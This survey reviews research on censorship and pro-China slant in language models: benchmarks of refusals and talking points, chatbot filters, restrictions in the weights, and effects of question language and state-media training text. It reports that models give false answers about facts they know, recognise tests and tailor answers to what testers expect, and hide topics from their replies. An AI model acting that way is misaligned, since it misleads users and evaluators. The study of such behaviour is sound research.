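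Some answers tell the reader almost nothing, even though the model does not refuse the question. One example concerns a July 2025 scandal in which food contaminated with industrial pigments gave hundreds of children lead poisoning. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers about 30 topics and more than 100 prompts, reports that when asked about the scandal, DeepSeek said the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health and that it had already taken steps to investigate. DeepSeek's replies to follow-up questions about who was responsible were equally vague.

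Ozerov found in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. His test for Vals AI put hundreds of open questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in five languages. The questions asked for facts, opinions or views on what ought to be done. He also varied what the models were told about their users and how they were asked to respond.

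Chinese models do not always endorse the Chinese government's positions. When asked "does china violate human rights?", Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. But Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, found that GLM-4.7, an older Z.ai model, consistently failed to answer sensitive questions and tended to stop generating text as soon as it identified a sensitive element, such as a mention of activists. Z.ai may have loosened its restrictions between versions, but the two tests may also have accessed the models in different ways.

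Ozerov's chart ranks 25 models, apparently from most to least pro-China. Developer origin predicts a model's place better at the two ends of the ranking than in the middle. The first six models are all Chinese: DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, followed by the newer Qwen3.8 Max, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 is seventh. The next seven are a mix of four Chinese models and three American ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro in fourteenth place. The last eleven models are all from outside China, and xAI's Grok 4.7 is last.

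When Ozerov forced models to reply with a structured yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially. The models were much more likely to show signs of recognising a test, and they reasoned about which answer the tester expected. An earlier study that relied on multiple-choice questions may therefore have measured something different from what chatbot users see. Running Chinese models inside coding-agent software, which lets a model carry out tasks rather than just chat, typically reduced refusals, endorsements and the overall lean.

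Image-reading models seem to be changing in the same way as text models. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes this change. Some of the images in its benchmark came from the China Digital Times archives, which preserve pictures censored from the Chinese internet.

One possible reason for the shift is China's testing standard, which has limited refusals since early 2024 and so encourages developers to train in approved answers instead. But the standard evidently allows other approaches, since DeepSeek helped draft the national version and still releases models that refuse often. Endorsement is also not entirely new, since Naseh and colleagues found in 2025 that most of R1's censored replies were stock answers favourable to China. Pan and Xu's questions differ from Ozerov's, so comparing their results cannot show how far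 refusal rates have fallen.

### Balanced answers and official talking points

If a model can censor by answering as well as by refusing, researchers need to grade what it writes. On 28 September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark that grades responses to 967 hand-picked questions on subjects including Tiananmen, Xinjiang, political opposition and internet censorship. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the benchmark sorts responses into balanced explanations, repetitions of the Party's position, evasions and refusals. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17 to 41% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, which fits Ozerov's finding that DeepSeek is the exception among recent Chinese developers.

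Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time, 29 percentage points more than the best Chinese model, and France's Mistral Small did so 92% of the time. The 22-point gap between Claude and Mistral suggests that the benchmark also picks up differences unrelated to Chinese censorship, perhaps including caution about politics in general. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with Chinese models. However, it published its method and example answers, which lets others check the grading.

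*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often models comply with requests involving political claims. Its control set consists of 50 accurate claims critical of China, for instance that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests, or that Uyghurs in Xinjiang have suffered mass detention. The benchmark tries to separate censorship from general caution by comparing a model's compliance rate on these claims with its rate on other harmless political claims.

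Ten of the nineteen models showed drops of less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the ordinary claims and 83% of those critical of China, so its refusals reflect broad political caution rather than protection of Beijing. Without the ordinary claims as a control, a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen could be mistaken for caution about disinformation. The benchmark's creators attribute two Chinese labs' low scores partly to political censorship.

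In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives. The underlying rates were low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

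In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with an expanded set of questions. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English, and the rates in Spanish and Arabic were minimal. The Chinese-language rate was about as high as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These figures are not directly comparable with the September ones because the questions changed. The score is the share of talking points that a model agrees with, so a bare refusal would presumably not raise it, although CAISI describes the result as a measure of censorship.

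President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and the Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's selection of talking points therefore deserves scrutiny, though other testers with different interests have found a gap in the same direction. The published censorship scores cover only models from 2025. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards against misuse. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking.

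### Official language in answers about other countries

Training a model to give approved answers about China can also change what it writes about other places. For example, when Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending China's internet governance. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found propaganda in R1's answers on culture and lifestyle as well as politics, though hardly any in English.

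*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Bratislava, is the broadest test of this spillover. In April 2026 the study asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The questions ranged from a country's cuisine and geography to its elections, press freedom and treatment of minorities, and some were about its position on international disputes. Only the country's name changed between versions of a question, so the study could check whether the country or the topic caused a change in the answers. Taiwan was analysed separately because all four models treated it as a special case, which left 5,760 English answers about the 36 countries.

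Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer scored 0 if it dealt with the country in question and mentioned China only where relevant, and 1 if it made mild, unnecessary references to China. It scored 2 if material about China replaced much of the answer, and 3 if it barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. The scale did not measure accuracy, so a harsh or mistaken answer about the United States scored 0 unless it used Beijing's framing.

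In one typical failure, Kimi was asked how Australia views the international order. It began with a sentence about Australia, then moved to China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The same phrases turned up across models and countries, including "non-interference in internal affairs", "win-win cooperation" and Xi Jinping's slogan about "a community with a shared future for mankind".

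On sensitive topics, Kimi's answers switched to official Chinese messages about a third of the time and DeepSeek's about a quarter. Across all topics, 551 answers, or about one in ten, were partly or completely diverted in this way, and about 68% of these diversions were complete. Questions about food, geography and most economic matters did not produce diversions. The answers did not appear to depend on whether a country was friendly or hostile to China, so the author suspects that sensitive words in the question trigger the official reply.

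The author then repeated the test with machine-translated Mandarin questions. On the ten most affected topics, the share of answers scoring 2 or 3 rose from 24% to 59%, but the models differed widely:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS attributes the spillover to China's content rules. The rules probably contribute, but GLM and Qwen seldom diverted English questions, and much of Qwen's English rate seems to come from one question about each country's policy on Taiwan. All four developers face the same rules, so companies must have some freedom in how they meet them. Kimi's and DeepSeek's methods seem to affect users outside China more than the rules require.

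Each model answered each question only once, which weakens any claim about a single country, such as Estonia or Mongolia. This matters less for the averages, since each model answered every question about 36 countries. The author set the models to give nearly the same answer each time, so repeating a question would have added little. Rewording it would have been a better check, particularly if certain words trigger a different kind of answer.

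A second weakness is that a model judge scored the answers, rather than a panel of people who didn't know which model wrote each one. The test also included no American or European models, so it doesn't show how often a judge would find unnecessary references to China in their answers. That rate is probably low for complete diversions into Party language, but less certain for milder cases.

The most serious problem is that the author accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions on to various hosting companies. These companies may add their own system prompts or run altered versions of the models, and CEIAS acknowledges that accessing the models in other ways does not always give the same output. The results describe what an OpenRouter user would have seen in April 2026. It is unclear whether a local copy of Kimi K2.5 would answer a question about Australia the same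 way.

### Why the estimates differ

The main tests give very different impressions of how strong the effect is:

| Source | Chinese models tested | What counts | Chinese models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Four, mostly from 2023 | Refusals, in Chinese | 10–60% | 0–2.8% |
| Jarvis AI, on Aleph Alpha | Six, including DeepSeek V4 Pro | Any answer that is not balanced | 59–83% | 8–30% |
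| TechRepublic, on CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 | Misleading talking points | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese | 2–3% |
| CEIAS | Four, tested in 2026 | China displaces the subject, on ten topics | 24% in English, 59% in Chinese | Not tested |

Misreporting accounts for a little of the disagreement. CEIAS gives Pan and Xu's range for Chinese models as 30 to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM's 10%.

Most of the remaining differences between studies come from what researchers ask and what they count. Aleph Alpha chose subjects that are sensitive in China, and counts refusals, evasions and endorsements all as failures to give a balanced answer. CAISI counts only agreement with particular talking points, so a model that refused two-thirds of all questions would do badly on Aleph Alpha's measure but might do well on CAISI's. Even a simple refusal rate can depend heavily on which questions are asked. DeepSeek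 V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions, but only 22.5% of the different set in Waight and colleagues' *Model Audit*. CEIAS's results likewise fall from 24% on the ten most affected topics to about 10% over all 40.

Results from questions chosen for their sensitivity are more relevant to a journalist or student asking about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, but they would greatly exaggerate the problem for someone who mostly asks about other things. A low average failure rate, however, can hide the fact that a model fails almost every time on a few subjects.

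Results also depend on which model is tested and in which language. In Pan and Xu's study, BaiChuan refused six times as often as ChatGLM. In the CEIAS test, GLM-5 appeared only slightly affected in English, but in Mandarin, 62% of its answers on the ten most affected topics discussed China instead of the subject asked about.

Finally, tests of the same model may disagree because they used different versions of it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to DeepSeek's R1 and measured how far its answers departed from those of a group of mostly Western models. R1 stood out in all ten categories of question, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about sensitive subjects in US politics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable and neither departed significantly from the group.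 The result is hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' finding that R1 kept its restrictions when they ran it on their own computers, unless Amazon's version differed from the published model in its instructions, settings or weights.

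## Which part of a Chinese system holds back the answer?

A user who asks DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen and gets no answer cannot tell why. A filter may have rejected the question or deleted a finished answer, or the model may have refused. Someone who downloads the model avoids the filters but not the effects of training.

### Filters around the model

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) identifies where five Chinese chatbots block answers. The researchers wrote 80 questions with three experts on Chinese information controls. In March 2025 they asked every chatbot each question five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They recorded both the data the company's server sent to the browser and the text shown on the screen, so they could sometimes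 read an answer that an ordinary user could not.

All five services blocked some questions on arrival and cut off or hid some answers that the model had started or finished writing. Between these two stages, a chatbot with web search may look up pages for its answer. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes blocked the reply after the search had returned results, and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before any results came back.

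When the researchers asked who leads China, for example, Qwen's model wrote an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping. The server sent that answer to the browser, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 | Output (53%) |
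| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Input (89%) |

The study counted only blocks by filters, not refusals or official talking points that came from the model itself. Doubao's low figure therefore doesn't mean it is the most open of the five.

If the input filter on DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen rejected a question once, it did so all five times the question was asked. All four filters rejected the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about "May 35th", an indirect way of writing 4 June, the date of the crackdown. This consistency fits the keyword lists that China's national standard describes, although the researchers could observe the filters only from outside.

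The output filters were inconsistent. Counting each service separately, they caught 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of those on all five attempts. A model words its answer differently each time, and the filter probably reacts only when a sensitive name or phrase appears. Getting an answer on the second attempt therefore doesn't show that the policy has changed, and a study that asks each question only once will measure this filter poorly.

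The effect of web search is harder to interpret. Excluding questions it rejected on arrival, DeepSeek answered 88% of the time when it skipped the search and only 22% when it completed one. Web pages may introduce sensitive names that the output filter then catches. But searches are triggered by DeepSeek's own system, which may search more often on the most sensitive questions. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, answering 95% of the time after a search and 80% without one.

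Ablove and colleagues also ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same consistent input blocking. The filters therefore affect people abroad, even though the Interim Measures cover only services to the mainland public. The rates describe the services only as they were in March 2025, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have since released newer models.

### Restrictions in the weights

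R1 kept its restrictions when Naseh and colleagues ran it locally, without DeepSeek's filters. To separate these restrictions from ordinary safety refusals, they used "local censorship" for questions that R1 avoids but the comparison models answer, and "global censorship" for requests that models from many companies decline, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Many prompts in an existing collection on sensitive Chinese subjects asked for help with something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83% of the prompts in the collection.

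Naseh and colleagues took topics from censored articles in the China Digital Times archives, sorted them into 96 categories, and gathered questions about them, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. They dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored.

The researchers then generated 30 new questions for each category to measure how often R1 censors. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90% in another 20. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. The categories cover subjects that Chinese censors already target, so the rates would be lower for Chinese politics in general.

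DeepSeek's V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored its answers to only 13% of the original 10,030 questions. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two models, because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 failed. They also used V3 through Microsoft's cloud service instead of running a local copy. But R1 also censored its answers to the new questions at high rates, which suggests that selection does not explain the whole gap and that R1's own training added much of the censorship.

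Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for refused topics without starting from a list of Chinese subjects. Their program gathered candidate topics and tested each with six requests, counting a topic as refused if the model failed to help with at least half. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. It refused topics including:

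- Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang
- protests, human rights and censorship
- the Chinese political system and state secrets
- sensitive historical events and the COVID-19 pandemic

Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 answered questions on all of these topics. All three models refused questions on human trafficking, fraud, self-harm and weapons, which matches the division between local and global censorship. Rager and colleagues note that their method cannot show whether developers trained a refusal deliberately or the model generalised it from other training. Their result also conflicts with that of Naseh and colleagues, who found censorship in fewer than 0.2% of replies from what appears to be the same model. However, Rager and colleagues seem to have used a compressed copy.

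Other evidence comes from the activity inside models as they process text. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a program to break down the activity of two models into patterns, called features, that both models share or only one has. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama, although they had not set the program to look for politics.

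Changing the strength of Qwen's Party-alignment feature changed how closely its answers followed the official line, and strengthening Llama's feature produced claims of American superiority. This is good evidence that the weights themselves can carry a national slant, in both Chinese and American models. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a Party-alignment feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it is not an independent case.

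### Reasoning and reply

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the censored replies that Naseh and colleagues describe, the reasoning section was empty. Rager and colleagues found an empty section in 96% of DeepSeek-R1-70B's refusals, but also before some short, harmless answers. When they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. An empty section is therefore a common sign of censorship, but skipping the reasoning rarely causes a refusal by itself.

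In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found a different pattern, in which R1 reasoned about the subject and then avoided it in its answer. They took 646 topics from censored articles and asked R1 in Mandarin, through DeepSeek's developer interface, to comment on each. Twelve requests got no reply. Four of these returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which points to a filter. In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the 9/11 attacks.

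Matching words is a crude way to detect suppression. It can count an answer as suppressed because it discusses a protest in different words, and it would miss a stock patriotic paragraph that repeats the word "Taiwan". R1's many stock answers tend to name their subject, which probably helps to explain why only 13% of the requests count as suppressed here, when R1 censored nearly all of the questions in most of Naseh and colleagues' categories.

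Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to V3, had V3 write an answer from it, and compared the result with R1's own answer. Words such as "government", "data" and "transparency" were often missing from R1's answer. But "dimension" and "core", which have no obvious political meaning, were often missing too, so part of the difference may come from V3's style.

The gap between reasoning and reply also doesn't show which part of the system caused it. The same weights produce both, so training could have taught the model to drop the subject when it starts its answer. DeepSeek's interface could also have altered the answer afterwards. Repeating the test on a local copy would help separate these explanations.

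Censored models have often learned the facts they deny. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models frequently gave false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly.

### Rules that a model states for itself

China Media Project asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation. The model replied that the world increasingly views China positively, and cited the country's renewable energy, poverty reduction and Belt and Road investments. It did not mention that views of China were broadly negative, though improving, in 2025 polling by the Pew Research Center.

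The researchers also had Qwen3 write out the rules it was following, which included keeping the answer positive, focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism. When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, Qwen3 listed using neutral and objective language instead. For a question about China's human rights reputation, the rules included avoiding direct references to Western countries or their standards. For other countries, they included giving both positive and negative points.

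Such a list is weak evidence of how Alibaba trained the model. A model cannot look up a record of its training, and it writes a list of rules by producing likely text. The researchers also worded their question as if the rules existed. They got the same list each time they asked, but this shows only that the output is stable. China Media Project acknowledges that it is still testing the method.

The contrast between countries is more informative, because the researchers changed only the country and the list changed too. Together with the one-sided answer, the contrast suggests that Qwen3 treats China differently, whether or not anyone at Alibaba wrote those instructions.

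A model's description of its own restrictions can also be incomplete. When Rager and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-70B directly which topics it would refuse, it listed subjects such as hacking and fraud but none of the Chinese political topics it refused in practice.

### Pretraining or post-training

If a restriction is in the weights, either stage of training could have put it there. For example, Chinese models might have learned to recognise sensitive subjects that other models don't distinguish from ordinary ones. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested this by checking whether simple classifiers could tell politically sensitive questions from harmless ones using only a model's internal activity.

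The classifiers scored 100% on the questions used to train them, but this was uninformative because they did equally well when Frank shuffled the labels at random. In a harder test on subjects left out of their training, they scored between 94% and 100% across eight models. They scored 99% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, as high as on most of the Chinese models. An American model therefore also distinguishes these subjects internally, and the important difference is in how each model responds to them.

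That response can change from one version to the next. Frank found that refusals fell from 25% to zero across three generations of one model family, while the answers became more slanted towards the Party's account. The size of the increase in slant is uncertain because a model judge scored it, and in a related test model judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. The fall in refusals comes from a separate count.

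In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training. They trained the earlier version to reproduce the later version's internal activity on thousands of ordinary chatbot prompts, which removed most of the general differences between the two. They then measured how much the two versions' activity still differed on 518 groups of ten prompts.

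The largest remaining difference was on politically sensitive topics about China. In the same comparison for Meta's Llama 2, the two versions differed less on these topics than on the average group of topics. So post-training does not always have this effect, and something in Qwen's post-training probably changed how it handles Chinese politics.

The signal was modest, and much weaker than in models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour. In an early DeepSeek model, the Chinese topics ranked in the top 5% of groups but not first. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that the comparison cannot show whether Alibaba intended the change. It would also miss most of any slant from pretraining, because both versions of the model would share it.

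## Does the language of the question matter more than the developer's country?

Users can often change a model's answers about China by asking in another language. CEIAS, for example, found far more diverted answers when it repeated its questions to Chinese models in Mandarin. There are two rival explanations for the differences between models. A model's stance may follow its developer, whose training data, instructions and legal duties shape the model's answers in every language. Or it may follow the language of the question, because a model answering in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text, whoever trained it.

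If a model's stance depends on its developer, an American model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o should give similar answers in Chinese and English. If it depends on the language of the question, GPT-4o's answers in Chinese should resemble DeepSeek's answers in Chinese. To find out, researchers have to ask models from more than one country the same questions in more than one language, because comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English changes both the country and the language.

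### Nineteen models in six languages

The test by Buyl and colleagues covers the most countries. In it, 19 models described 3,991 political figures and then rated their own descriptions. Six of the models are American, four Chinese, three Russian and two French. Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have one each. Every model answered in whichever of the six official UN languages it supports: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

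The researchers labelled the political figures with 61 tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. They calculated the average rating of the figures with each tag for every combination of model and language, then looked for the axes along which these averages varied most. An axis running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish generally fell towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end. A second axis, running from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for 11.3%.

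When writing in Chinese, models rated supporters of the People's Republic of China higher, and its opponents much lower, than they did in other languages. Answers in Russian were relatively critical of the West. Results in English, French and Spanish were similar, with relatively high ratings for figures associated with human rights, equality, minority groups and environmentalism. In Arabic, models relatively favoured advocates of the free market.

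Ratings also differed by the developer's region. Models from Western countries gave relatively high ratings to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. The two models from Arab countries rated such figures relatively low, and their ratings differed most from those of the other models. Chinese models gave especially low ratings to China's critics. These regional differences resembled the differences between the regions' main languages, so the gap was widest when both region and language changed. American models writing in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models writing in Chinese did, and rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders lower.

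These results show that both factors matter, but they don't establish which matters more. The regional averages partly reflect language, because some models, such as YandexGPT, answered in only some of the six languages. The models also rated their descriptions in the language they had written them in, so language could have affected the rating as well as the description. Buyl and colleagues subtracted each language's overall average, which corrects for models giving higher ratings across the board in one language. It would not correct for models giving higher ratings only to certain kinds of people in that language, such as generals in Russian.

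Models from the same country also differed when they answered in the same language. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok differed most. Gemini gave higher ratings to figures associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, while Grok gave higher ratings to those associated with national sovereignty, centralised authority and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

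Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with economic strategy and central planning. Qwen was also comparatively favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model to China and Russia. Language and country can't explain these differences, since both were the same for the two models. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for the Chinese market and that Alibaba has more international ambitions. The models studied, including Grok 1.5 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024 or earlier, so the companies' current models may differ considerably.

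### The same writing tasks in English and Chinese

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) measured the effects of language and developer's country on the same scale. They collected 13,374 news articles by American outlets about China and by Chinese outlets about the United States, and drew 30 issues from each group. The issues included China's control over Tibet, Xi Jinping's approach to governance and the American approach to gun violence. They inserted each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as one for a detailed outline of a report, using three framings and both languages. This gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.

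Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into five stances, from wholly supportive to wholly critical, or marked them as refusals. Of the six candidate judges the researchers tested on 500 human-labelled texts, Gemini agreed most closely with the human labels.

The table gives the percentage of texts that wholly or mostly supported the issue minus the percentage that criticised it. These differences were calculated from the published distributions.

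| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On the China issues, switching to Chinese made every model more supportive, by between 17 points (Llama) and 43 points (Qwen). The average gap between the Chinese and American models was about 9 points in English and 24 points in Chinese. Both American models were more supportive in Chinese than either Chinese model was in English. On these issues, the language of a text predicted its stance better than the developer's country did.

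On the US issues, the developer's country mattered more than the language. Changing the language moved each model's score by only 5 to 10 points, while the gap between the two countries' models was 13 points in English and 28 in Chinese. Writing in Chinese made the American models more supportive and the Chinese models more critical. However, a supportive text doesn't always favour the United States, because the list of issues comes from Chinese news and includes topics such as cooperation between China and Russia against the United States.

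Lim and Röttger compared the overall effects of language and developer's country using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions of stances are identical and rises as they move apart. The average was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between the two countries' models. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it depends on having equal numbers of Chinese and American issues. Language mattered more for Xi's approach to governance and China's handling of COVID-19, while the developer's country mattered more for American economic policy and influence in Latin America. Including more issues like the last two could have reversed the overall result. Replacing one of the models might also have reversed it, since there were only two from each country.

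### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues propose that American models write more favourably about China in Chinese because governments influence foreign models through the text available online. A government that controls its country's media publishes a lot of favourable text and removes criticism, and a company that collects web pages in that language trains its models on what remains. The government could influence models this way without intending to, and without the company knowing. Waight and colleagues tested the idea in six studies.

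The first study found the 1.64% overlap between CulturaX's Chinese documents and state-coordinated media, or more than 3.1 million documents. The researchers compared the collection with 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government-written scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted a web document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. The match rate ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate for football and the weather.

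Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The official wording had spread to other parts of the Chinese internet, so a company that left out those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

To find out whether commercial models had also been trained on such text, the researchers tested whether they had memorised 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media. Each phrase was 20 words long, and the models were given the first ten. Versions of GPT and Claude completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data, but it can't show how much they affected the opinions the models express.

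The Llama 2 experiment tested that effect directly. In it, 6,400 scripted articles made answers more favourable almost 80% of the time. Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese text, which made it easier to isolate the influence of the new documents.

Waight and colleagues also asked each model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model's answer was yes, as was the answer from a version trained on 64,000 ordinary Chinese web documents. The answer from a version trained on unscripted state-controlled news was that the political system is a hybrid. Training on the same number of scripted articles produced the answer that "China is a democratic country".

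The training also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and smaller in Korean and English. This fits the idea that a model draws most on text in the language of the question. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of state media on a commercial model, because Llama 2 was trained on the articles last, and later text tends to influence a model more.

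The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language a model had used. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and chose the one originally in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the originally Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

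With model judges, the rates were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The more capable model from each company had the larger gap. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States, which suggests that Chinese answers are not simply more polite about governments in general.

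The gap also appeared with real people's questions from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Half of the political requests in the ChatGPT conversations were for text such as school essays or work documents, and 30% were for information or opinions. A slant in the essays and documents can reach people who never used the chatbot.

Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. China was not one of them, so the comparison tests the idea on new cases. They asked models about each country's politics in both its national language and English. In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language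 were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

The trend was similar when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It did not appear when they used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so the models are not simply more positive about governments in general when answering in those languages. But the trend is still a correlation between countries, which differ in many ways besides press freedom. A small country with a controlled press may also have few independent websites in its language for other reasons, such as poverty.

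None of the six studies proves that state media caused the slant in GPT or Claude, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with a copy that never saw state media. The argument depends on combining the Llama 2 experiment, which shows that such text can cause a slant, with the other studies, which show that the text is present and that commercial models behave as expected.

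### Newer models

The commercial models in the six studies were old by the time the work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The research assistants judged answers GPT-3.5 wrote in November 2023, and even the comparison of 37 countries used answers from early 2025. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that companies had essentially retired all of these models. So the researchers repeated the analyses with newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and added recent models from DeepSeek and xAI.

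Waight and colleagues report that the findings "hold steady". In a comparison of 38 countries using GPT-5.5, answers in the national language were again more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Readers can explore both the newer and the original results on the companion website.

Ozerov, who was not part of the research team, ran a check with models from the autumn of 2026. He asked questions about China in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. Most of the Chinese and American models gave more pro-China answers when asked in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger for the Chinese models.

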